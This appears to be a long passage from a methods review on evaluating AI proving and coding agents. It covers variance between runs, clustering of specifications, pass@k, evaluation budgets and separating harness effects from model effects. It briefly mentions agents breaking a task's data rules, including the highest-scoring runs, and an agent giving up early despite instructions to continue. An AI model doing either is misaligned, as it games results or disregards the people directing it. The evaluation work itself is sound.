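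A pilot is the best guide to how many tasks will be discordant, meaning that only one of the two agents solves them. If there is no pilot, Wang's rule of thumb puts the variance of the difference between two models on a task at roughly r(1 − r), where r is their solve rate. This suggests that about a quarter of tasks will be discordant when both solve around half. Two agents of very different strength will have more discordant tasks. Codex and Opus disagreed on 21 of Vero's 43 repositories.

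### Specifications that pass and fail together

Specifications in the same Vero repository share code, lemmas and invariants, and one attempt covers them all, so the benchmark's 2,705 specifications shouldn't be treated as separate tasks. When the Huffman library didn't compile, for example, Opus failed 127 specifications at once, which may have lowered its overall rate by more than 4 points. Codex at xhigh effort passed 87.3% of specifications in code-and-proof mode, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of only 1.3 points either way because it assumes that each specification is a separate task.

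If every repository had m specifications, and any two results from the same repository had a correlation of ρ, the variance would be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the simple value. With Vero's average of 63 specifications per repository, a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure) would widen Codex's interval from 1.3 points either way to about 5.5. If all the specifications in a repository passed or failed together, the interval would be about 10 points either way, the same precision as 43 tasks would give.

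Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate this effect from the data. The method takes every pair of results in the same group, multiplies their differences from the average score, and adds the products to the variance. The corrected errors were 1.9 and 3.1 times the simple ones on two question-answering benchmarks with related questions, but only 1.1 times on a third, so it is better to calculate the correction than to guess it. The correction is imprecise when there are few groups, and for Vero it may be simpler to compare one score per repository.

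A few tasks can also account for the whole gap between two configurations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, but by 0.300 on one of those tasks. An evaluator can check for this by leaving out one repository at a time and recalculating the gap.

Clustering matters less for a claim about the tested tasks themselves if the agent attempts each one separately. In SeVerus, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each solved about 20 levels that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and failed none that Sonnet solved. Silva and colleagues report p < 0.00001 for these results. Each level had its own fresh attempt, so this is sound evidence about those levels. But the levels come from only six quests, and levels of the same quest often require the same lemmas. If each quest is counted once and scored by the highest level solved,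 Sol beat Sonnet on five quests and tied on one, while Luna beat it on all six. The p-values are then 0.06 and 0.03, which is much weaker evidence about Verus projects in general.

### How much agents vary between runs

#### Proof tasks

Evidence from repeated runs on proof tasks is scarce, and the best comes from CoCo-Prover. Yao and colleagues ran their system three times with Gemini-3.5-Flash on all 427 problems in CLEVER, VERINA and AlgoVeri. It solved exactly the same problems each time. The cost averaged $969.80, with a standard deviation of $89.50, or 9.2% of the mean.

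The solved sets were identical, so W is close to zero for this system on these problems. If five of the problems had each had a 50% chance of being solved in any run, three runs would have agreed on all five about once in a thousand times. Extra attempts would have added almost nothing to the pass rate. This may not hold for other agents or harder tasks. CoCo-Prover could spend up to $30 per problem and tries another route when a proof gets stuck, so it recovers from many unlucky starts within a single attempt. Sol and Luna, with $5 per attempt, each solved some SeVerus levels in one attempt but not in another.

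The researchers also ran CoCo-Prover three times with each of three models on a subset of 30 problems, ten from each benchmark. Every run solved all 30, but the cost varied. In six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the standard deviation of the cost was below 9% of the average, but for GPT-5.6-Terra on AlgoVeri it was 34%, or $5.29 on an average of $15.47. They attribute this to AlgoVeri's proofs varying widely in length, so that one unlucky way of splitting up a proof changes the cost considerably.

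Yao and colleagues describe the 9.2% spread as an order of magnitude smaller than the cost gaps their comparison relies on. That seems too generous, because CoCo-Prover's savings over Gemini CLI on these benchmarks were only about two to five times the spread. Its 9.5% saving over Codex on AlgoVeri is even less certain. If costs vary independently from problem to problem, the 34% spread measured on ten problems corresponds to about 15% on the 52 that both systems solved, which is larger than the saving. Codex's own variation would add to that, but the researchers repeated only CoCo-Prover's runs. A standard deviation from three runs is also very rough, and under the usual assumptions the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

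The cost of an individual task varies more between runs than the total does. On the string-splitting task from CLEVER, the prover Humanize, which is built on coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, cost $10.74 in one run and $6.01 in an earlier one. Humanize works in rounds, each with a fresh worker. In the more expensive run, the first eight rounds failed, costing $9.05 in total, and the ninth succeeded. The worker in round 3 had proved part of what was missing but did not save it in the solution file, so later workers had to rediscover it. The cheaper run took three rounds. CoCo-Prover's proof cost $2.36, so Humanize was about 4.5 times as expensive going by the later run and 2.5 times going by the earlier one.

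#### Ordinary programming tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, provide much more data on ordinary programming. They ran 12 setups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a Python project. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

In one of these setups, the average pass rate was 34.4% and the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. The variance formula then gives a W of about 0.11, half the total variance of a single run. The example of 15 coin-flips in 43 tasks, where W is 0.087, is therefore not exaggerated, at least for the fairly weak open-weight models in that study.

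Bjarnason and colleagues also found where the runs diverge. Part of the randomness is deliberate, because a model normally picks each token at random from the likely ones. Turning this off did not make the runs identical, because small numerical differences on the servers still change a token now and then. In one example, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Long proof attempts have many more points where runs can diverge like this.

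How much scores vary between runs depends on the model. In *EvoWeb* (2026), where agents build web applications over a series of requests, Claude Fable 5's score had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs. The standard deviation was about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose scores differed by only 0.001. An evaluator should therefore repeat the runs of both agents rather than assume that their scores vary equally.

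Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures apply only to claims about the same 500 tasks. Repeating runs on those tasks cannot show that a 2-point lead would hold on a different set.

Comparing agents on a single task takes many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. The spread between runs of one pairing was larger than the range of the six averages. When they drew three runs of each and compared agents using the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of draws. They estimate that telling two agents apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. Their task has a continuous score rather than a pass mark, so these numbers don't carry over to proofs,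 but the result suggests that a few attempts at one theorem are not enough to choose an agent.

### Pass-at-k and best-of-several results

Many papers on theorem proving report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that solves a theorem 30% of the time will solve it within five attempts 83% of the time.

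To estimate pass@k from m attempts with c successes, researchers calculate the chance that k of those attempts, chosen at random, would include a success:

1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is then averaged over all tasks. A stricter measure, *pass^k*, is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and its formula is C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k). Bjarnason and colleagues found a pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for the same agent on the same tasks.

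Comparing one agent's pass@5 with another's single-attempt rate is meaningless. Even when both agents get the same number of attempts, k, which one leads can depend on k. In an invented example, agent A has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while agent B always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others. B leads 60% to 40% with one attempt per task, but A leads 92% to 60% with five.

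Pass@k describes a sensible way to work on proofs, because the checker identifies valid ones. A user can run five attempts and keep any that passes. But five attempts with a $5 limit each can cost $25. Under equal budgets, a fair comparison sets one $5 attempt against five $1 attempts, or against five sequential attempts that share $5.

Attempts are comparable when they have the same budget, not the same number of restarts, because some harnesses restart internally. Humanize's nine rounds counted as one attempt, and so would the hundreds of sub-agents that EasyProver can start. Provers that rely on many cheap samples may do badly under this rule. Yao and colleagues left out Goedel-Code-Prover, which was designed around its own fine-tuned model and repeated sampling. With a general model and one attempt per problem, it failed within a $5 budget on problems that coding agents proved for less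 than 50 cents.

Reporting the best of several complete runs is harder to defend. The invented agent from the start of this section solves 21.5 of 43 tasks on average, but the best of its five runs would typically solve about two more. Nobody could get that result on purpose, because the extra tasks come from choosing a lucky run after seeing the scores.

Choosing the best result is fine when the aim is to get something useful rather than to rank agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better model, even though three were far too few to rank the agents. Before choosing, they rejected attempts that broke the task's data rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Proofs also need to pass the full acceptance check before anyone picks the shortest or cheapest one.

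### Spending a fixed evaluation budget

#### More tasks for a general claim

If an evaluator can pay for N attempts per agent and has an unlimited supply of tasks, the variance formula becomes (kV + W) ÷ N, which is smallest when k is 1. For a claim about tasks of this kind, adding new tasks is therefore better than repeating the same ones. With 200 attempts and the invented agent's V and W, 200 tasks with one attempt each give a standard error of 3.5 points, while 50 tasks with four attempts each give 6.1.

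The supply of good tasks is usually limited, because someone has to write and check every specification. Once the evaluator has used them all, only more attempts per task can improve precision. In Miller's example, there are 198 questions of varied difficulty, and the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. Going from one to ten attempts per question lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 because of an error in one of the variances.) Even unlimited attempts would lower it only to 5.7, so most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats.

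When agents attempt each task several times, the evaluator should average each agent's results on each task and then compare the averages. If the claim is meant to apply beyond the tasks tested, 40 tasks with five attempts each provide 40 observations, and treating the attempts as 200 separate observations would make the result look much more certain than it is.

#### More attempts on borderline tasks

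For a claim about a fixed set of tasks, repeating tasks that the agent always solves or always fails adds no information. Suppose the evaluator can afford 129 attempts at the 43 invented tasks, where 28 have predictable results and the agent solves each of the other 15 half the time. With three attempts at each task, the standard error of the number solved is 1.1 tasks. With one attempt at each of the 28 predictable tasks and the remaining 101 spread over the other 15, it falls to 0.75. The second plan also costs less, because tasks the agent always fails are expensive to run.

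Borderline tasks are hard to identify. If the evaluator reruns only the failures and counts any success, the score becomes a best-of-two result. A safer procedure is to use a pilot to find the tasks that are borderline for either agent, give both agents the same number of new attempts at them, and exclude the pilot attempts from the score.

An evaluator who makes several attempts at a task should keep the share that succeeded rather than reduce it to solved or unsolved. If the true success probability is 0.6, a majority vote of three attempts labels the task unsolved 35% of the time. With five attempts the figure is still 32%, and with 25 it is 15%. The search in SeVerus relied on such votes. In the longest TLA-RS quest, success stayed near one half over a wide range of levels, and the 95% interval for the highest reliably solvable level was about 100 levels wide.

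#### Small sets for frequent tests

A developer who changes an agent every day can't run hundreds of tasks after each change. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) looked for tasks that are informative even when run only once. Conn used data from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with four published trials for each of up to 50 configurations, repeatedly drawing one trial per configuration and calculating how well the result on each task correlated with the configurations' overall scores. When agents received partial credit for the tests they passed, only 22 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 95% of the draws. The number fell to 11 when each task was scored as pass or fail.

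Conn's tool picks the most consistent tasks that fit a dollar budget and keeps the set fixed. In a case study, a revised set of instructions cut the cost of an evaluation from $4.18 to $1.75 and raised the score by 6 points, but only the drop in cost was statistically clear. Conn intends the method for comparing two versions of the same agent and advises against using it to rank different agents. A developer of a proving agent could apply this method to the share of specifications proved in each repository.

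#### A plan for $2,000

With a limit of $5 per attempt, $2,000 pays for at least 200 attempts by each of two agents. If the evaluator has 200 suitable tasks and expects 30% of them to be discordant, meaning that only one agent solves them, then one attempt per agent on each task can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in solve rate. The result supports a claim about tasks of the same kind.

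If there are only 43 tasks, the money covers four attempts at each. If each agent has a 50% chance of solving 15 of them on any attempt and its results on the rest don't vary, the evaluator could detect a difference of about 18 points across all 43 with one run per agent, or about 9 points with four. The evaluator should state that the result applies only to those 43 tasks.

In both cases, the evaluator has to fix the number of attempts before seeing the results. Testing for significance after every batch, and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05, makes a false positive more likely. With five equally spaced tests, two equally good agents would appear to differ about 14% of the time rather than 5%.

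## Whether a difference in pass rates is due to the agent's architecture

With enough tasks and repeated runs, an evaluator can show that one configuration really proves more than another, but not why. The reason matters to people who build agents because they can copy a good *architecture* but not another company's model. Architecture here means the way a harness organises its loop, tools, context and sub-agents.

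In Vero, changing Codex's effort setting affected the number of full solves more than switching between vendors' agents did. In code-and-proof mode, Codex with GPT-5.5 fully solved 27 repositories at xhigh effort, but only 2 when Ye and colleagues ran the same model at medium effort. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 8. Effort therefore made a difference of 25 repositories, while the vendors' agents differed by 19. In proof-only mode, these differences were 19 and 15. An evaluator who saw only the comparison between vendors could easily mistake Codex's lead for evidence that it has the better design.

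### What changes between a Codex row and a Claude Code row

At least eight things usually change at once when a results table moves from Codex to Claude Code:

| What differs | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model | In AutoSpec, Claude Code solved 73.0% of the tasks with Opus 5.5 and 3.8% with Opus 4.5. |
| Effort setting | Two vendors may both offer "xhigh", but the label need not mean the same amount of reasoning. |
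| System prompt | It tells the model how thorough to be and when to stop. |
| Tools | They determine how easily the model can search a library or edit a long proof. |
| Context management | It determines what the model rereads and what it loses during a long attempt. |
| Price | It sets how many tokens a dollar limit buys. |
| Speed | It sets how many steps fit into a time limit. |
| Version | Vendors update their harnesses often, so two studies of "Codex" may test different programs. |

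A single comparison gives one number, which can't be divided among eight causes. This problem affects all the direct comparisons of Codex and Claude Code on program proofs in the earlier sections. Vero, AutoSpec, SeVerus, VeriBench and the CLEVER audit all used both harnesses, but none ran the same model in both. Their results can be used to rank configurations, but not to show that either harness is better designed.

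### One model in two harnesses

The most direct way to test a harness is to keep the model fixed and change only the harness.

#### A tailored agent for Verus

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) compares a tailored agent with a generic one on 849 proof tasks from real Rust systems. The tailored agent has a planner that looks at the current errors and picks one of more than 16 specialised agents, such as those for induction or bit arithmetic. It also keeps a history of failed attempts and decides whether to accept each revised proof. The generic agent was an ordinary coding agent given a short prompt, the Verus verifier, a program that detects cheating, and a copy of Verus's standard library.

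| Model | Solved, generic | Solved, tailored | Cost per attempt, generic | Cost per attempt, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% | $0.81 | $0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% | $1.30 | $0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% | $6.65 | $1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% | $5.61 | $1.47 |

The tailored agent helped the two weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones, and all four differences are too large to be due to chance. A team that tested only o4-mini would conclude that specialised provers are far better, which is the opposite of what it would conclude from testing only Sonnet 4.5.

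Syntax errors explain part of the reversal. With the generic agent, o4-mini's final proofs contained syntax errors on 38% of tasks, compared with 0.9% for Sonnet 4.5. The tailored agent includes Verus tutorials and tools for repairing syntax, which Sonnet hardly needed. The tailored agent also made Sonnet work on one error at a time. On one function from a memory allocator, Sonnet needed ten such steps and ran past the time limit, whereas with the generic agent it rewrote the proof in three tries and finished in two and a half minutes.

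The ranking also depends on whether agents are compared by pass rate or by cost per solved task. Dividing the cost per attempt by the pass rate gives about $6.90 per solved task for Sonnet 4.5 with the generic agent and $2.20 with the tailored one. The tailored agent costs less per solved task with all four models.

However, the two agents differed in more than their harness. The tailored agent worked until it succeeded or reached 20 steps or 20 minutes, while the generic agent could stop at any time. With o4-mini, the generic agent stopped after 3.3 minutes on average and the tailored one after 12.8. Some of o4-mini's gain may therefore come from a rule against stopping early, which anyone could add to a generic agent. For Sonnet 4.5, the 20-minute limit works against the tailored agent, as the memory-allocator example shows. The generic agent also varied by model, with OpenAI's Codex used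 for o4-mini and GitHub's Copilot CLI for the other three.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the agent, because pass rates with the generic agent ranged from 17% to 94% (the latter for Claude Opus 4.5), while switching agents changed a model's pass rate by at most 24 points. This holds for their results, but both ranges depend on which models and agents they chose to test. For example, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 differ by 14 points with the generic agent, and Sonnet 4.5's pass rate falls by the same amount when it is run with the tailored agent instead.

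#### Tree search and a plain loop

Yao's master's thesis includes a much larger jump for a single model. On 423 Lean tasks that required both code and proofs, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% in an older harness and 60.3% in a new agent loop. It would be easy to credit the loop with all 36 points, but the new setup differed in four ways:

- Reasoning was off in the old harness and at medium effort in the new one.
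- The old harness built a new prompt for each try, with only the latest failed code and its errors, while the new one continued a single conversation.
- The new harness let the model search Lean's mathematics library.
- The limit rose from five model calls to ten.

GPT-5.4 submitted code only about 3.5 times per task in the new loop, fewer than the five tries the old harness allowed, so extra compiler feedback doesn't explain the higher pass rate. Using more tokens doesn't fully explain it either, because the new loop solved more tasks than the old harness at the same number of tokens. But the experiment can't separate the effects of reasoning, memory and search.

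The thesis also includes a better-controlled test. Yao built several tree-search harnesses in which a parent agent proposes strategies and sub-agents try them. He ran them with the same model, effort, tools and limit of 50 model calls as the plain loop.

| Design | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Tokens per task, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, one conversation | 95.0% | 57.0% | 52,000 |
| Search over partial proofs | 67.8% | 49.6% | 75,000 |
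| Search over partial proofs, able to resume sub-agents | 66.4% | 47.0% | 73,000 |
| Search over conversations | 81.8% | 49.9% | 57,000 |
| Search over conversations, new sub-agents inherit one | 88.2% | 54.8% | 55,000 |

The plain loop, the simplest design, had the highest pass rate with both models. With GPT-5.4 it solved about 29 more tasks than the best tree search, a gap too large to be due to chance, however much the two sets of solved tasks overlap. It also used the fewest tokens, though the token counts leave out repeated reading of cached text and so don't fully measure cost.

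Judging from the logs, the reason may be lost context. In the first tree search, new sub-agents inherited the parent's conversation but not the results of earlier library searches. They made 11.5 searches per submission, compared with 5.3 in the plain loop, and often repeated each other's work. In the last design, new sub-agents usually continued from an earlier sub-agent's conversation. Those that started after a first failure made 3.8 searches per submission, down from 8.1 in the previous version, and the overall pass rate rose by 6.4 points. This is good evidence that keeping the context matters, because the change was made to fix a specific, diagnosed problem and reduced searching as intended.

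The result still depends on the budget. On the 62 hardest tasks, which involve arithmetic on very large numbers, the best tree search solved 22 within 20 calls and the plain loop solved 20. Within 50 calls, the plain loop solved 54 and the best tree search solved 45. The difference at 20 calls is too small to mean much, but the plain loop's lead at 50 shows why an architecture should be tested at the budget its users will have.

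### Several models crossed with several harnesses

Running two vendors' models in one common harness removes the difference between harnesses, but that harness may suit one model better. The older harness in Yao's thesis read only the first code block in each response. GPT-5.4 always wrote exactly one block, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than one in 53.9% of its responses, often improving its answer in later blocks that the harness discarded. Sonnet may also have benefited from reasoning visibly in its answers while reasoning was officially off, so it is unclear which model the comparison favored.

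A better design runs the same set of models in every harness. The best examples come from outside formal verification, so they show how models and harnesses can interact but not which harness is better at proofs.

#### Agents that write verifiers

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing programs that judge whether solutions to 222 computing tasks are correct. Despite the name, the tasks involve no proofs. The score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

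One study ran 19 models in an independent harness called Pi and seven of them in their vendors' own harnesses as well. The vendor's harness raised the pass rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash by 15.0 points and that of Claude Opus 4.8 by 12.2. Codex, OpenAI's harness, lowered the pass rates of all four OpenAI models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol's by 26.6 points.

Comparing two products can be a misleading way to compare their models. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code scored 66.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 26.2, a gap of 40 points. In Pi, the same two models scored 54.0 and 52.9. By that comparison, nearly the whole gap comes from the harnesses. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.3 in Claude Code, about 20 points below Opus, which would mean the models account for half the gap. Neither split is more correct, because the effect of changing the model depends on the harness, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

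Three models ran in all five harnesses:

| Model | Pi | Claude Code | Codex | mini-swe | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 54.9 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9 | 46.3 | 26.2 | 35.8 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.2 | 48.9 | 26.1 | 40.5 | 39.9 |

GPT-6 Astra came first in all five harnesses, so its lead doesn't depend on which one is used. The order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen varied by harness. Sol beat Qwen by almost 13 points in Pi, tied with it in Codex, and lost to it in the other three.

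Yin and colleagues generated the programs only once for each configuration and did no significance tests, so the smaller gaps may be noise. Reasoning settings also differed between harnesses. In the surviving logs, Opus ran at high effort with thinking on in Claude Code, but with thinking off in Pi wherever the setting was recorded, so some of Opus's 12-point gain may be due to effort. In a separate test, switching GPT-6 Astra from low to high effort changed its score by about one point or less in both Pi and Claude Code, but effort could affect Opus differently.

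#### A harness away from its own model

*kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026) tested four harnesses on a tax investigation. The agent had two hours to reconstruct five years of a fictional company's sales-tax records and deliver corrected figures, a memo and a reusable program. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the model, OpenCode scored 0.542 out of 1, micro-cc scored 0.528, and Codex and Claude Code both scored 0. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, Claude Code scored 1.000 and micro-cc scored 0.9986, at almost the same cost.

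The two zeros came partly from a poor fit between harness and model. Claude Code's tool for reading PDFs returned images, which DeepSeek couldn't use on that connection, and the agent spent 94 minutes taking inventory of the files. Codex ran without its usual patch and search tools because the connection didn't support them, and it lost 14 minutes when the model repeated the same text for 71,447 tokens. By the end, Codex had done some good analysis but had produced none of the required files, which were all the grader checked.

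This was one task with one run per harness, and Salapa built one of the harnesses, micro-cc. But OpenCode, which Salapa didn't build, scored highest with DeepSeek, and the PDF problem is visible in the logs. So before comparing two harnesses on the same model, an evaluator should run a pilot to check that every tool works with that model. Otherwise the comparison may mostly measure compatibility. The same concern applies to AutoSpec, where GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 ran in Claude Code and might have scored higher in another harness.

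Slow responses from the model can also lower an agent's pass rate. When Yang and colleagues first ran their tailored agent with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model they hosted themselves, other jobs on the server made many of the agent's requests time out. The pass rate was much lower than when the agent later had the server to itself.

### Removing one component

Comparing two harnesses can show that one gets better results from the same model, but not which of its components is responsible. An *ablation* tests a component's contribution by removing it and leaving the rest of the harness unchanged.

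Yao and colleagues did three ablations of CoCo-Prover on 30 function-sized problems with Gemini-3.5-Flash.

| Version | Solved | Total cost | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 30 | $110.94 | |
| Without the automatic tactics | 29 | $117.39 | +5.8% |
| Without the router that chooses each action | 29 | $155.20 | +39.9% |
| Without the lemma planner | 27 | $157.06 | +41.6% |

The numbers of solved problems are weak evidence of what each component contributes. If removing the lemma planner had no true effect, three discordant tasks would still split three to nothing, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time. A difference of one task carries no information about direction. The problems were also too easy to reveal a harmful component. The complete system solved all of them, so removing a component could not have increased the number solved, even if it would on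 harder problems.

The costs are more informative. Repeated runs of the complete system mostly varied in cost by less than 9% on these problems, so increases of about 40% are probably real, although each reduced version ran only once. The 5.8% increase from removing the automatic tactics could be due to chance, and the effect differed by benchmark. Costs rose by about 12% on two of the benchmarks and fell by 5.8% on the third.

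The ablations therefore support a claim about cost on small problems. They don't explain CoCo-Prover's most striking result, its lead over coding agents on Vero's whole repositories, because none of the three reduced versions ran on Vero. All three also seem to have kept the graph that records open goals and the lemmas they depend on. The graph may be the most important part of the design, but nobody has tested the system without it.

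Ye and colleagues found that in 65 of Vero's 82 full solves, at least one lemma helped to prove five or more specifications. This suggests that finished proofs need shared lemmas, but it doesn't show that a harness must plan them explicitly, because the agents invented these lemmas without a separate lemma planner.

Tools are easier to ablate than a whole planning system. Yang and colleagues removed two from the generic agent, its copy of the Verus library and its cheating detector. With both tools, GPT-5 proved 26% more tasks than without them, Sonnet 4 24% more and Sonnet 4.5 9% more. They removed the tools together, so the effect of each is unknown. The weaker models gained more from the tools, as they did from the tailored agent.

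#### Near-perfect scores without an ablation

The EasyProver harness nearly solved several older benchmarks, but those scores don't show how much its architecture contributed. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that they did no ablations and didn't run its model, Claude Fable 5, without the harness. The parallel sub-agents may have been essential, or Fable 5 might have done nearly as well in a plain loop.

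There is some reason to take the second possibility seriously. EasyProver resolved all 189 tasks in VERINA, but in Yao's thesis the older GPT-5.4 solved 96.3% of his version of that set in a plain loop with at most 50 calls. The two tests weren't identical, and easy benchmarks can't show what parallel search adds on hard ones. A better test of how much the harness contributes would be to run Fable 5 in Claude Code, with the same spending limit, on a random sample of the AEGIS statements, of which EasyProver proved only 52.7%.

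### Two conflicting results for Codex on Vero

The hardest case to interpret is a disagreement between two papers that tested the same harness on the same benchmark. In Vero's proof-only mode, Ye and colleagues found that Codex with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort completed 25 of the 43 repositories (58%). Yao and colleagues found that Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra completed one (2.3%), while CoCo-Prover with the same model completed 23 (53.5%). The first paper's result suggests that a general-purpose agent can handle whole repositories, while the second's suggests that the task requires a specialised architecture.

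| | Ye and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
| Effort | xhigh or medium | Not given in the main text |
| Limit per repository | 90 minutes | $60 and eight hours |
| What counts as solved | Every specification passes in a fresh copy of the repository, using only permitted axioms | Lean accepts the target theorem and the proof uses no generated axioms |
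| Codex's full solves | 25 at xhigh, 6 at medium | 1 |

Several possible explanations can be ruled out or don't go far enough.

Codex had more than five times as long in the experiment where it did worse, so a shorter time limit does not explain that result. The $60 cap is unlikely to have stopped it early. On the string-splitting task from CLEVER, Codex with Terra spent $8.67 in 43 minutes, and at that rate 90 minutes would cost about $18. GPT-5.5 had finished 23 of its 25 repositories within 45 minutes.

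**Faulty tasks.** Ye and colleagues repaired specifications in nine repositories before their evaluation. If the CoCo-Prover experiment used an unrepaired copy, those nine could have been impossible, but the other 34 would have been unaffected.

Terra may well be worse than GPT-5.5 at working unaided, since it is a cheaper member of the GPT-5.6 family. But CoCo-Prover completed 23 repositories with it, so it is capable of at least some of these proofs. Terra and GPT-5.5 also scored almost the same in Codex on VerifierBench (31.0 and 30.3), although that benchmark tests writing test programs, which is a different skill from writing proofs.

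Yao and colleagues argue that an agent will be overwhelmed if it keeps all of a repository's obligations in the context of a single long conversation. That may have happened to Codex with Terra, but it can't be a general limit on this kind of harness, because Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 25 repositories.

The most obvious other explanation is effort. At medium effort, Codex's default in Vero, GPT-5.5 completed only six repositories. If Codex with Terra also ran at medium effort, most of the conflict would disappear, and the remaining gap between six and one would be small enough to be luck.

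Codex may also have stopped before reaching the eight-hour limit. In SeVerus, GPT-6 Luna often gave up after 20 minutes despite instructions to continue. The CoCo-Prover paper doesn't include Codex's instructions, so readers can't rule out early stopping.

Grading may also have contributed to the difference. If Codex rewrote a theorem, Vero's grader would restore the original and check whether the proof still works, while another grader might fail the whole repository. The two papers' descriptions of what counts as solved don't make clear how each would treat this.

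Two other coding agents did badly in the same experiment. Gemini CLI completed three repositories and DeepSeek Harness completed none. This could mean that specialised provers have a large advantage with cheaper models, or that all three agents had the same unhelpful instructions or faced the same strict grading. The current evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Resolving the conflict would be fairly cheap. The researchers could first regrade each experiment's saved files with the other experiment's grader, which needs no model calls. They could also publish the cost of each Codex attempt and the reason it ended. If neither step explained the difference, they could rerun Codex with Terra at both medium and xhigh effort, using Ye and colleagues' instructions. With a $60 limit per attempt, this would cost at most $2,580 per effort setting. They could then run CoCo-Prover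 with GPT-5.5 to see whether its architecture still helps a model that does well in Codex.

Until someone does this, CoCo-Prover's lead of 23 to 1 is strong evidence that it beat Codex as configured in that experiment, but not good evidence that specialised provers beat coding agents on repositories in general.

### When to compare whole products

Comparing Codex and Claude Code as their vendors sell them is still reasonable. A team choosing a tool for next month gets the model, prompt, tools and price together, and doesn't need to know which of them is responsible for the difference. For that team, Vero's 27 to 8 result is useful evidence that Codex at xhigh effort was the better choice for those repositories with a 90-minute limit.

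A comparison that holds the model or harness fixed can mislead a buyer. On VerifierBench, running Opus 4.8 in Pi would have understated the pass rate a Claude Code customer gets by 12 points. Vendors design their models and harnesses to work together, and it would be odd to remove that advantage when judging which product works best.

The evaluator should then use configurations that buyers would use. If a product's default effort is medium, the evaluator should report the result at medium effort as well as the best result, because many users never change the setting. If the buyer has a dollar limit, the evaluator should apply the same limit to both products, even though one vendor's tokens cost more.

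A result about a whole product also goes out of date quickly. Ye and colleagues tested version 0.140.0 of Codex, Yin and colleagues tested 0.149.0 and Salapa tested 0.164.0, all in 2026. Because a product comparison doesn't identify the cause of a lead, nobody can predict whether the lead will hold after the next update to the model or the harness. A builder needs to know the cause, which requires a more controlled experiment.

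| Claim | Comparison it requires | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| This product proves more of these tasks within this budget. | Complete configurations with the same tasks, budget and acceptance check | Codex and Claude Code on Vero |
| A higher effort setting helps this product. | The same harness version, model, tools and prompt at two effort settings | GPT-5.5 in Codex on Vero |
| This harness gets more out of this model. | One model at one effort setting in both harnesses, with the same budget and stopping rule | The plain loop and tree search in Yao's thesis |
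| This harness is better for most models. | Several models in each harness, with repeated runs and a check that every tool works | Yin and colleagues, though not on proofs and without repeated runs |
| This model is better whatever the harness. | Both models in several harnesses, with the same order in each | GPT-6 Astra on VerifierBench |
| This component causes the improvement. | The full system with and without it, repeated on tasks where the improvement appears | Yao and colleagues' ablations, though only on small problems |
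| Specialised provers beat general-purpose agents. | Several of each kind with the same models, all well configured and under the same budget | CoCo-Prover and three coding agents, though with only one prover on whole repositories |
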